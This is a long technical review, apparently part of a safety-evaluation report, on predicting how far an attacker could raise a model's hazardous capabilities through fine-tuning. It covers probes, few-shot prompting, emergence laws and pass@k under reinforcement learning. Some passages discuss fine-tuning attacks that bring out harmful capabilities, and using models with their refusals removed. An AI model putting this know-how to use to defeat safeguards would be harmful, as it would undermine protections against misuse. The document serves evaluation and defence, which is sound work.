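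Fine-tuning also seems to favour information that is easy to extract. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) trained the small model GPT-2 on tasks in which two features of the prompt predicted the reward equally well. When they separated the features after training, the model tended to rely on the one that a probe could learn more easily. They measured ease by description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which is low if the probe becomes accurate after few examples. Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning had found the same tendency. Description length may therefore give some indication of how much data an attacker would need, unlike a single accuracy figure.

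*Physics of Language Models*, by Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), contains the clearest case of a probe predicting fine-tuned performance when loss does not. They invented biographies for 100,000 people, trained small models on them from scratch, fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. A model trained on one fixed biography per person predicted the first token of each fact in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, but after fine-tuning it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, answered 96.6% correctly.

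Both models would have had excellent loss on the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's nearly linear probes could distinguish them, but only with activations from early in the biography. A probe for the employer, applied after the person's name but before any of the facts, was right about 2% of the time in the first model and almost always in the second. Applied just before the employer's name, it was almost always right in both. An evaluator should therefore take activations at a point where the model has only the information that an attacker's question would supply, because a probe on the last line of a complete protocol could miss such a difference.

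### Probe accuracy and results after fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze provide the best direct evidence that probes can forecast the results of fine-tuning. They took facts that language models already contain, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word. For example, the answer for every place in Europe might become "crab", and the answer for every place in Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of the places and tested whether it gave the right word for others. If the model draws on its knowledge of continents, it should answer "crab" for Munich after learning that Paris goes with "crab".

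They did this for 70 kinds of fact in 11 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they fitted a probe for each kind of fact and measured how often the model recalled the original answer. Within each model, probe accuracy correlated with fine-tuned accuracy at 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 kinds of fact, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for recall. After controlling for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how common the subjects are in text, the correlation for probes was still 0.70 to 0.82.

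The fine-tuned models' mistakes support the same conclusion. The team translated each wrong animal back into the original kind of answer. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of these errors, compared with 8.8% when the team shuffled the errors among subjects. For the model's own top three answers, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

These are strong results, but the probe and the fine-tuning task are very similar. Both involve learning to sort subjects into the same groups from a few dozen or more examples and then sorting new subjects, so a correlation is unsurprising. By contrast, debugging an experiment or writing an exploit requires a sequence of decisions and can't be reduced to choosing one category. The correlations are also across kinds of fact within one model. They could help an evaluator guess on which topics an attacker could most easily improve that model, but they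 don't show that probes can be used to determine which of two models is more dangerous.

Very few studies correlate probe accuracy with fine-tuned accuracy across language models, and none seems to have done so for hazardous tasks or for the large generative models an attacker would choose. Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz (2022) came closest in *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing*. They fitted probes for seven linguistic properties at each of 12 layers in 25 small, older language models built to classify text rather than write it. A regression on three of each model's 84 probe scores predicted fine-tuned accuracy on six classification tasks with errors 42% to 81% smaller than those of a regression on random numbers.

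This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the team made 20 of the 25 models by copying four others and deliberately damaging the copies with training on scrambled text. Telling a healthy model from a damaged one is much easier than ranking competitive models. There are also about 95,000 ways to choose three scores out of 84, and with only 25 models, some of those combinations will fit well by chance.

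Related research scores a model's frozen activations to decide which model to fine-tune. *LogME* (2021) compared such a score with published fine-tuning results for eight language models, and the score ranked them perfectly on three of seven tasks. *Evidence > Intuition* (2022) tested the same score and found that its predictions became noticeably less accurate when fine-tuning changed the whole model, because the activations changed too. An attacker with the weights can fine-tune the whole model. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) works with modern generative models, but it estimates how well a checkpoint performs now, whereas forecasting requires estimating how well it could perform after an attack.

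A poor probe score does not rule out hazardous capability after fine-tuning. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that a linear probe can only establish whether a linear boundary separates the categories. The activations may encode the information nonlinearly, and fine-tuning, which can change every layer, may make it linearly separable. More flexible probes can find nonlinear patterns, but they can also memorise their training examples. An attacker who fine-tunes on new data can also teach the model things that no probe could have found beforehand.

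### A forecast or a small attack

Fitting a probe to hazardous labels is a kind of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains a single new layer on top. So when the task is to produce a number or choose an option, a probe's score on properly held-out items is a lower bound on the best score fine-tuning could reach, as the result of any other attack would be, rather than a forecast of it. If a probe on Evo 2 ranks mutations with a correlation of 0.159, an attacker with the same labels can do so too. Wei and colleagues include both probing and fine-tuning among the things their attacker might do.

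The dangerous tasks for a language model mostly involve producing text or taking actions. A probe can recognise a faulty step in a protocol or a vulnerable line of code, but it can't correct the step or exploit the code. Using a probe to forecast capability after fine-tuning therefore depends on the untested assumption that a model whose activations distinguish right from wrong steps will learn to produce the right ones.

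Because a probe's performance depends partly on the labels used to train it, an evaluator should refit the probe with, say, 50, 500 and 5,000 labels and report the results at each size for both the model being tested and the unrelated model. A model that far outperforms the unrelated one with 50 labels is much more useful to an attacker than one that needs 5,000, especially where each label requires a laboratory experiment.

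The labels and the finished probe also need protecting. A probe for a model of Evo 2's size is a list of about 4,000 numbers, and anyone who has it and the public weights can use it immediately. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes probes built for defence, to flag worrying sequences in environmental samples, but its code and data are available only on request because of the risk of misuse.

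Some assessments of internal state use no hazardous test items. *Evaluation without Generation* introduces Gaussian probing, which feeds random internal states into a model and records how a fine-tuned add-on changes the responses. It distinguished harmful from benign add-ons without producing any output. This matters when testing whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, because the law restricts generating test images. The method audits already fine-tuned models, and nobody appears to have adapted it to predict how fine-tuning would change an unmodified model.

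## Performance with solved examples in the prompt

An evaluator can also put solved problems from the hazardous task in the unmodified model's prompt, add a new problem, and check the model's answer. Unlike a probe, this tests what the model can produce. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, set the usual terms for these prompts. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. Many-shot prompts, with hundreds or thousands of examples, became practical once models could read much longer inputs.

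### Learning without changing the weights

Write p_θ for a model with weights θ, and (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) for n problems with their answers. Given a new problem x, the prompted model draws its answer from

p_θ(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ, x).

Fine-tuning uses the same examples to find new weights θ′, and the tuned model answers from p_θ′(y | x) with no examples in the prompt. In-context learning puts the examples in the prompt instead. They change the model's answers only while they are in the prompt, and the weights stay the same.

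Prompting with solved examples and fine-tuning on them each give a curve of accuracy against the number of examples, n. The two curves might be similar, since both methods depend on what the model learned in pretraining. If ten examples in the prompt raise a model's accuracy from 30% to 50%, the model probably had most of the ability already, and fine-tuning should bring out at least as much.

The two processes may work quite differently, though. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, 2024) restricted a model so that each example could draw only on others near it in the prompt, while the new problem could still draw on all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. They suspect that the model mostly looks up examples relevant to the new problem instead of working out a rule from the whole set. Yang, Guo and colleagues (*From Copying to Composition*, 2026) tested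 17 models on problems where these two strategies lead to different answers, and about a third favored the answer copied from a nearby example over the one that followed the rule. If a model is looking up examples, its performance should level off once the prompt covers the common cases, and this plateau reveals little about how much fine-tuning could improve it.

### Measuring the curve

The number of examples in the prompt can greatly affect a model's score, and the best number differs between models. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) tested five models with zero to eight examples, scoring them by macro F1, which resembles accuracy but gives every category equal weight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.53 with no examples, 0.86 with one and 0.55 with eight. Llama 3.3 70B did best with none (0.91) and fell to 0.64 with two. Each score comes from 200 test items, so a gap of two or three points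 could be noise, but these gaps are far larger. An evaluator who tested the 8B model only with eight examples would have scored it 31 points below its one-example result. It is safer to test with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and more examples, up to the context limit (the longest input the model can read), choose the best number on separate validation items, and publish the whole curve.

Results also vary with the choice and order of examples. Bertsch and colleagues averaged over ten random shuffles of the training data. Reordering the examples changed less than half as many answers with 1,000 examples as with ten. But grouping the examples by category lowered one model's score by 25.7 points when the prompt held 1,169 examples. The evaluator can also pick the most similar solved examples for each new problem. On a set of bank customers' queries, this beat random choice by 51.5 points with one example but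 by only 4.9 points with 1,500. Picking examples this way requires access to the whole collection, so the attacker's data budget should include all of it, not just the few examples in each prompt.

A long run of compliant answers in the prompt may make a chat model refuse less often, so scores that rise with the number of examples could reflect fewer refusals more than greater skill. Evaluators can use the base model or a version with its refusals removed, and either way should report the refusal rate at each number of examples.

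The context limit is most restrictive for the most important tasks, because their examples are long. The bank queries averaged about 27 tokens each, including their labels. *MachineLearningLM* (2025), a study of many-shot prompting on tabular data, fitted 1,024 examples into about 131,000 tokens. If a lab procedure with its error and fix takes 2,000 tokens, a prompt of that length holds only 65 of them, whereas the context limit doesn't cap how many an attacker can use for fine-tuning.

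### The same data in the prompt and in training

Early comparisons of prompting and fine-tuning often used models of different sizes. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods using the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and the same number of examples. They found that fine-tuned models could generalise well to data unlike their training examples, which many researchers had considered a strength of prompting.

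Bertsch and colleagues extended the comparison to thousands of examples, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and five tasks of sorting short texts into 6 to 151 categories. For the version with the longest context, going from 10 to 1,000 examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the weights. On most tasks, LoRA stayed behind prompting even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually reached the highest accuracy, but it needed far more examples than fit in a prompt. On the task with 151 categories, neither kind of fine-tuning beat prompting at the same number of examples.

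*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found a similar crossover. Three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse, sharply so beyond 900 examples. Prompted accuracy may therefore be a fair estimate of fine-tuned accuracy for an attacker with little data, but too low for one with a lot.

Fine-tuning can also do much worse than prompting with the same information. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts either as training data or in the prompt. One data set contained statements that named a fictional celebrity and then gave a description, and the test asked for the name that matched a description. With the data in the prompt, the model scored close to 100%. After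 fine-tuning it scored close to zero, because it always chose names that had appeared as answers during training. Prompting also did better on syllogisms and on an invented procedure resembling differentiation. Its advantage was smaller on a hierarchy of 110 categories with nonsense names, and it barely helped with categories that had only one fact in the data. For the largest data sets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, so prompting did better there with less data.

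They then had a language model write rephrasings and reversals of the training data, along with further inferences from it, and added them to the fine-tuning set. This closed the gap, and in many cases the fine-tuned model outperformed the prompted one. An attacker could add such data too. In these experiments, the prompted score was a better estimate of the best score fine-tuning could reach than the score from an ordinary fine-tuning run would have been.

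Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got nearly the opposite result with artificial languages, which are sets of strings generated by fixed grammar rules. No model could have seen these strings in pretraining. They tested whether 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters gave higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with a single error, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With enough fine-tuning examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99, but with up to 32 examples in the prompt, scores varied widely. The table gives averages by model family. The fine-tuned column averages over training sets of 1 to 1,024 strings, so it partly reflects how quickly each family learned.

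| Family | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Llama 2 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Opt | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Pythia | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 | 0.59 | 0.88 |

The final fine-tuned scores were almost identical across families, so the prompted scores could not have predicted them. But the families rank in nearly the same order in both columns, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Prompted performance may therefore indicate something about how much data an attacker would need, although the evidence is weak because it comes from seven families whose scores differ by a few hundredths.

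Fine-tuning's advantage disappeared when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on languages with altered rules. Both methods then performed about equally, and they did well only on the language closest to the original. Prompting was more sensitive than fine-tuning to the symbols used. It did worst when the team kept the grammar but replaced the symbols with tokens that are rare in pretraining data. A model might similarly do badly with unfamiliar technical notation in a prompt but learn it easily through fine-tuning.

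*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports the one comparison of few-shot prompting and fine-tuning on a hazardous task, in chemistry. Few-shot prompting closed at most 17.5% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model, while fine-tuning closed 38.8%.

### At chance before tuning, above chance after

A prompted score can also miss the ability entirely. On some tasks, models score at chance until they reach a certain level of general ability and then start to improve, a pattern called emergence. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied this pattern in the open OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, using copies the developers saved at intervals during pretraining. In few-shot tests on four benchmarks, every copy of the smallest model scored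 at or near chance. Fine-tuning on the task lifted some of the same copies clearly above chance, and with more fine-tuning data, weaker copies improved too.

Unlike fine-tuning, going from zero to five examples in the prompt hardly changed the point at which models began to improve on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Prefix tuning, which trains a few artificial inputs and leaves the weights unchanged, did not move that point either. But LoRA moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at rank 1, its smallest setting. Some change to the weights, however small, seems necessary. Snell and colleagues did not try hundreds of examples, and they note that very long prompts might have a larger effect.

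*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the same shift in 56 base models from many developers. With five examples in the prompt, every model in the Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU, while Qwen 1.5 models scored much higher than other models trained with similar compute. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. After that, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 followed much the same trend, and accuracy depended mainly on pretraining compute. Without fine-tuning, the older models began to improve on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining. After fine-tuning on 64,000 questions, they began to improve at 5.6 × 10²⁰, about a twenty-third as much. A Pythia model's prompted score of 25% would therefore have been a poor basis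 for calling it harmless.

### The emergence law

Snell and colleagues used the shift to build a forecasting method, which they call an emergence law. It predicts when future models will start to succeed with a few-shot prompt, using only models that still fail.

They begin by fine-tuning several saved copies of a small model on different amounts of task data, often down to a few hundred examples. For any one amount, they describe accuracy as flat up to a point and then rising in a straight line:

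accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0).

L is the copy's pretraining loss, B is the floor accuracy, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. Stronger models have lower losses, so a higher E means weaker models can do the task.

They then let E depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

The parameters A, B, k, α and C are fitted to all the results together, with more weight on the runs with little data because those most resemble few-shot prompting. The forecast of few-shot performance is the value of E when D equals the number of examples in the prompt.

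Suppose, with invented numbers, that k is 0.01, α is 2, C is 1.6, A is 1 and B is 0.25. Then E, the loss below which accuracy starts to improve, is 1.63 for five examples and 2.08 for 1,000. A model with a loss of 1.9 scores at chance, 25%, with a five-shot prompt because 1.9 is above 1.63. After fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, it scores about 43% because 1.9 is 0.18 below 2.08.

Snell and colleagues fitted the law on the 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against the two larger models. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true E. To test how far ahead the method could predict, they removed the strongest copies from the fit and compared the compute used to train the best remaining copy with the compute at which models began to succeed.

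| Benchmark | Error in E, using all copies | Reach in pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |

The errors are small, but the fit depends heavily on which random subsets of the data are used. The team had drawn two subsets at each size, and when they used only one of them, the error on CommonsenseQA rose to 0.035 with one draw and 1.557 with the other. They also applied the law to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of problems. The law predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, but no Llama 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction.

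To forecast an attack, a developer would use the law in the other direction. They could fine-tune small models from the same family on the hazardous task, fit the formula, and then enter the large model's loss and the attacker's D to estimate the large model's fine-tuned score. In Snell and colleagues' results, models of different sizes with the same loss scored about the same after fine-tuning, which supports using this method within a family. The method requires several small attacks, so it takes more compute than the other signals but far less than attacking the large model. Nobody appears to have tried it on a hazardous task.

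Later work has made more use of the shift than of the law. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists the law separately from methods that predict performance from pretraining loss. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings with zero-shot ones. The average rank correlation between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without tuning to 0.76 with it. For one set of trivia questions, it rose from 0.23 to 0.74. Zero-shot scores evidently reflect how much training each model has had on a kind of test, as well as its underlying ability. For base models, perplexity before tuning predicted the rankings after tuning. These models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the result fits loss's better record as a predictor across models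 of different sizes.

Other findings complicate the idea of a single threshold. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten pretraining runs at each of several model sizes, varying only the random seed. The same simple ability appeared at different points in different runs, and in some runs of the smallest models it never appeared. A threshold fitted to one run may therefore be wrong for another. Yang and colleagues found that models start prioritizing the relevant parts of a prompt long before their accuracy rises above chance, so if two models both score 25%, one may be much closer to succeeding than the other.

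### Reading a high score and a low one

A high score on held-out problems, with solved examples in the prompt, is a lower bound on the highest score an attacker could reach by fine-tuning, because anyone with the weights and the examples can reproduce it. This assumes that the attacker may use the same prompt and that doing no training counts as one of the possible recipes. A low score shows very little by itself, and how much it shows depends on whether the model lacks the format, the facts or the skill.

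Format is the easiest of these to supply, and many low scores seem to come from its absence. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had models judge how well each MMLU answer completed the question, instead of picking a letter from a list, the newer models' lead over older ones fell from about 7 points to under 1, because the newer models had mostly got better at multiple-choice tests. Learning the format can also inflate the gains from prompting. In Bertsch and colleagues' tests of two larger models, part of the improvement came from the models learning which labels were allowed.

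An evaluator can remove much of this problem with a short round of harmless fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' multiple-choice training set also evened out scores on two other benchmarks after the team rewrote them as multiple-choice questions, so the practice questions need to share the test's format but not its subject. A developer could therefore train a model on ordinary exam questions before testing it on WMDP. However, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) warns that, for reasoning tasks, tuning the same base model on different data sets can give substantially different scores.

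A good few-shot score on factual questions is strong evidence that the model has stored the facts in a usable form. A poor score may mean that the facts are missing or that the model can't retrieve them from that prompt. Solved examples about other facts do little to distinguish these cases, and Zeng and colleagues' few-shot trivia scores failed to predict fine-tuned results on the same questions. It helps to test the model again with the relevant documents in the prompt. If it then answers well, the low few-shot score is no reassurance, because an attacker who has the documents can get the same answers without fine-tuning.

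Evaluators are most likely to trust a flat curve too much when the skill is new to the model. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) found that longer prompts reliably helped with classification and summarising but had inconsistent effects on science and symbolic reasoning. On algebraic tasks, *Iterative In-Context Learning to Enhance LLMs Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that accuracy levelled off at around ten examples and usually fell after 50. Debugging an experiment is probably more like these reasoning tasks than like classification.

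But training can change the shape of the curve. In *MachineLearningLM*'s tests, o3-mini gained only about 1.8% from many-shot prompts and GPT-5-mini about 4.7%, while a model with extra training in learning from examples gained more than 15% between 8 and 512 examples. The Llama 2 models that solved almost none of the APPS problems also showed the usual shift once Snell and colleagues fine-tuned them. For a skill like protocol debugging, a flat curve is a reason to fine-tune a smaller model from the same family and see whether its score changes.

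## Repeated sampling and telling good answers from bad

A model that gets a problem wrong on its first try may get it right on its fiftieth. Ordinary scores barely reflect such rare successes, but reinforcement learning depends on them. An evaluator can count them by sampling many answers from the unmodified model and grading each one. The results are usually summarized as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

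### Why reinforcement learning needs some successes

In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of answers to each training problem. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make answers that scored above the group's average more probable. If every answer is wrong, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if every answer is right. When each answer has a probability p of being correct, the chance that a group of G answers contains both kinds is

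1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For groups of 16, this is 39% when p is 3%, but only 1.6% when p is 0.1%.

Trainers often add a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, give the ideal outcome of such training as

q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to problem x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a success rate of p becomes

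p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

If β is 0.1, for example, a success rate of one in a thousand rises to 96%, one in a million rises to about 2%, and zero stays at zero. Real training raises low success rates less than this, because the model has to produce a success before the trainer can reward it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that later training can succeed only if the pretrained model gives enough probability to good answers, and that pretraining loss can be a poor guide to whether it does.

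### Estimating pass@k

Suppose an evaluator samples n answers to a problem and c of them are correct. For any k up to n, the standard unbiased estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 3 correct answers in 100, pass@1 is 3%. For k = 50, the fraction simplifies to (50 × 49 × 48) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 0.12, so pass@50 is about 88%. Putting the observed 3% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 78%, and on average that shortcut gives too low a figure.

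The pass@k estimate for a single problem is noisy. One correct answer in 100 samples gives an estimated pass@50 of 50%, and five give 97%. Evaluators therefore average over many problems. Yang (2026) shows in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* that adding problems improves a comparison between two models far more than adding samples per problem.

Failing every attempt does not prove that a model can't succeed. If it fails all of 256 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, about one in six groups of 16 attempts would contain a success for the trainer to reward.

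Guessing can also inflate pass@k. On a four-option quiz such as WMDP, random guessing has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, so pass@k is only useful for problems whose answers are hard to guess. Refusals also distort pass@k, so the evaluator should sample from the base model or from a version that doesn't refuse.

### Signals taken halfway through an attack

Developers often train reasoning models in two stages, first with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions and then with reinforcement learning. An attacker could do the same. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested whether measurements taken between the two stages predict the final result. They used over a million GPU-hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks, from school to competition level.

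The team made many supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all versions of each model. In one Llama setting, a version's score after supervised tuning explained only 43% of the variance in final scores. One reason was that repeated training on the same examples kept raising the supervised score but reduced the gain from reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest solutions had a similar effect.

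Two other signals did better: pass@64, estimated from 256 answers per problem, and loss on worked solutions held out from the supervised data, which rises when a model overfits. To test each signal, the team fitted a straight line to half of the versions and used it to predict the final scores of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. The table gives R², the share of variance explained. The 0.29 is calculated from the paper's reported gain of 0.50.

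| Model, and what varied in supervised tuning | Ordinary score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, amount of data and repetition | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Mistral, amount of data and repetition | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Llama, choice of examples | 0.58 | not applicable | 0.92 |
| Mistral, choice of examples | 0.73 | not applicable | 0.98 |

Some of these figures are rough, with standard errors of up to 0.32. The two better signals also had a higher rank correlation with final scores, at 0.90 to 0.98 compared with 0.69 to 0.78 for the ordinary score.

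None of these signals comes from an unmodified model. To use them, an evaluator would have to carry out the supervised half of the attack, then run reinforcement learning on a few versions to calibrate the line. This could still save a lot of time, since each reinforcement learning run took up to five days. Every comparison was between versions of the same starting model, so the results can help an attacker choose a supervised recipe but don't show which of two developers' models is more dangerous. Qwen3 4B also broke the pattern, because supervised tuning raised its scores substantially while its final results stayed about the same. Kang and colleagues excluded it from the prediction tests.

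Later work also found exceptions for pass@k. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 19 models that had learned logic puzzles through different kinds of supervised training. Ranking the models by pass@k at large k did not always match their ranking after identical reinforcement learning. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) used pass@k and answer length to choose a starting point for reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model. A later checkpoint with a higher pass@1 than the chosen one collapsed during training.

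Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on unmodified models in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies at intervals, and applied reinforcement learning directly to those copies. Copies with a higher pass@k beforehand generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, both on school mathematics and on harder competition problems. But the amount of pretraining varied widely between copies, so almost any measure of progress would have shown this trend. Early copies also responded unpredictably. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning could raise pass@1 on school problems from about 2% to 18%, but for copies with 4 to 10 billion tokens, runs with some random seeds never improved. The main results include only the runs that did improve.

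### Eliciting ability or creating it

Pass@k would be most valuable if it set an upper limit on what reinforcement learning could bring out of a model. If reinforcement learning can only make a model's existing solutions more common, a model that never solves a task in thousands of tries should be safe from an attacker who fine-tunes it this way. Li and Liu count a gain as elicitation if the model could already produce the behaviour within a practical budget, and as creation if training brings new behaviour within reach. The boundary depends on the budget, because a solution that appears once in 10,000 tries is accessible to someone who can sample a million answers but not to someone who can sample only a hundred.

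The best-known argument for a limit comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one try per problem, but their starting models solved more when given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the team read the base model's reasoning on the 25 hardest school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

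Other results fit the same view. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) obtained large gains in mathematics from very few problems, too few to have taught the model much that was new. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a model got right only after training, and found that the base model could solve all 29 within 64 tries. This is less surprising given that the base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on a single try.

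Yang then tested whether there was statistical support for base models overtaking their trained versions, using nine public models that included four of Yue and colleagues' main examples. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of the nine showed a supported crossing, and it was no longer supported after correction for multiple tests. Length limits can create or hide a crossing, because unfinished answers count as wrong and base models write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit on 30.6% of its answers and its trained version on 12.2%. With a much higher limit and 1,060 new problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 tries. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no supported loss.

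Some studies find that reinforcement learning clearly widens the range of problems a model can solve. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs. Within 256 tries, the model solved 85.7% of problems before training and 96.3% after. It solved 33 problems only after training and one only before. The gap was still shrinking, though, from 13.0 points at 128 tries to 10.6 at 256. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), three training methods raised a small model's pass@32 from 62.7% to between 69% and 74%, but the base model was gaining about twice as much from each doubling of the number of tries, so it might overtake the trained models with more tries. But *Flat-RLVR* (2026) found almost no net change at 256 tries with standard training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model newly solved 5.4% of problems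 and lost the ability to solve 6.3%.

The stage at which reinforcement learning starts may explain some of the disagreement. When Bansal and colleagues applied it directly to base models, it raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When they applied it after supervised tuning on the same questions, it raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that the models had already learned from supervised tuning the solutions they would otherwise have discovered during reinforcement learning.

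Even a correct average doesn't predict results on individual tasks. Yang describes two competition problems that a base model each solved in 14 of 128 tries. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On a small share of problems, training had led the model to give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, finds such losses mostly on problems the base model solves too rarely for correct answers to appear reliably during training.

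### Component skills and partial credit

A model may have every skill a task requires and still never complete it. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, trained a small model on invented biographies. Some questions required facts from memory, others required facts from the prompt, and the hardest required both. When the model had first learned both skills, reinforcement learning on the combined questions gave it a lead over its starting version that remained at 512 tries. When the model had instead trained directly on combined questions, its starting version caught up within 32 tries.

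Ordinary scores before reinforcement learning did not reveal this difference. Some versions trained on combined questions started with about the same score as the version with both component skills, but they barely improved during reinforcement learning, while the version with both skills nearly doubled its score.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring pass@k on the whole task, along with success on each component when the evaluator supplies the rest. In tests on three small models, mastering every component was not enough by itself. Reinforcement learning could fail when the model never sampled a complete solution, but it worked after a modest number of examples showed the model how to combine the skills. For a long attack on a simulated network, an evaluator could start the model at each stage and measure whether it completes the next step. High scores on the steps would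 be a warning even if the model never completed the whole attack, because a few demonstrations might be enough to teach it to combine them.

An attacker can also reward partial progress. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model to write programs that a computer could prove correct, using a reward with several stages. On held-out problems, with one try each, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581. A program can earn some reward without passing the final proof, so these figures aren't success rates, but they show how much training can improve a model that initially earns almost no reward.

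A low pass@k therefore doesn't limit what fine-tuning can achieve. It suggests only that reinforcement learning on the complete task, without demonstrations or partial credit, will have trouble getting started. Supervised examples can avoid that problem. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model can solve. In Yang's controlled runs, a supervised version stayed ahead of its base model up to 4,096 tries, while four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200.

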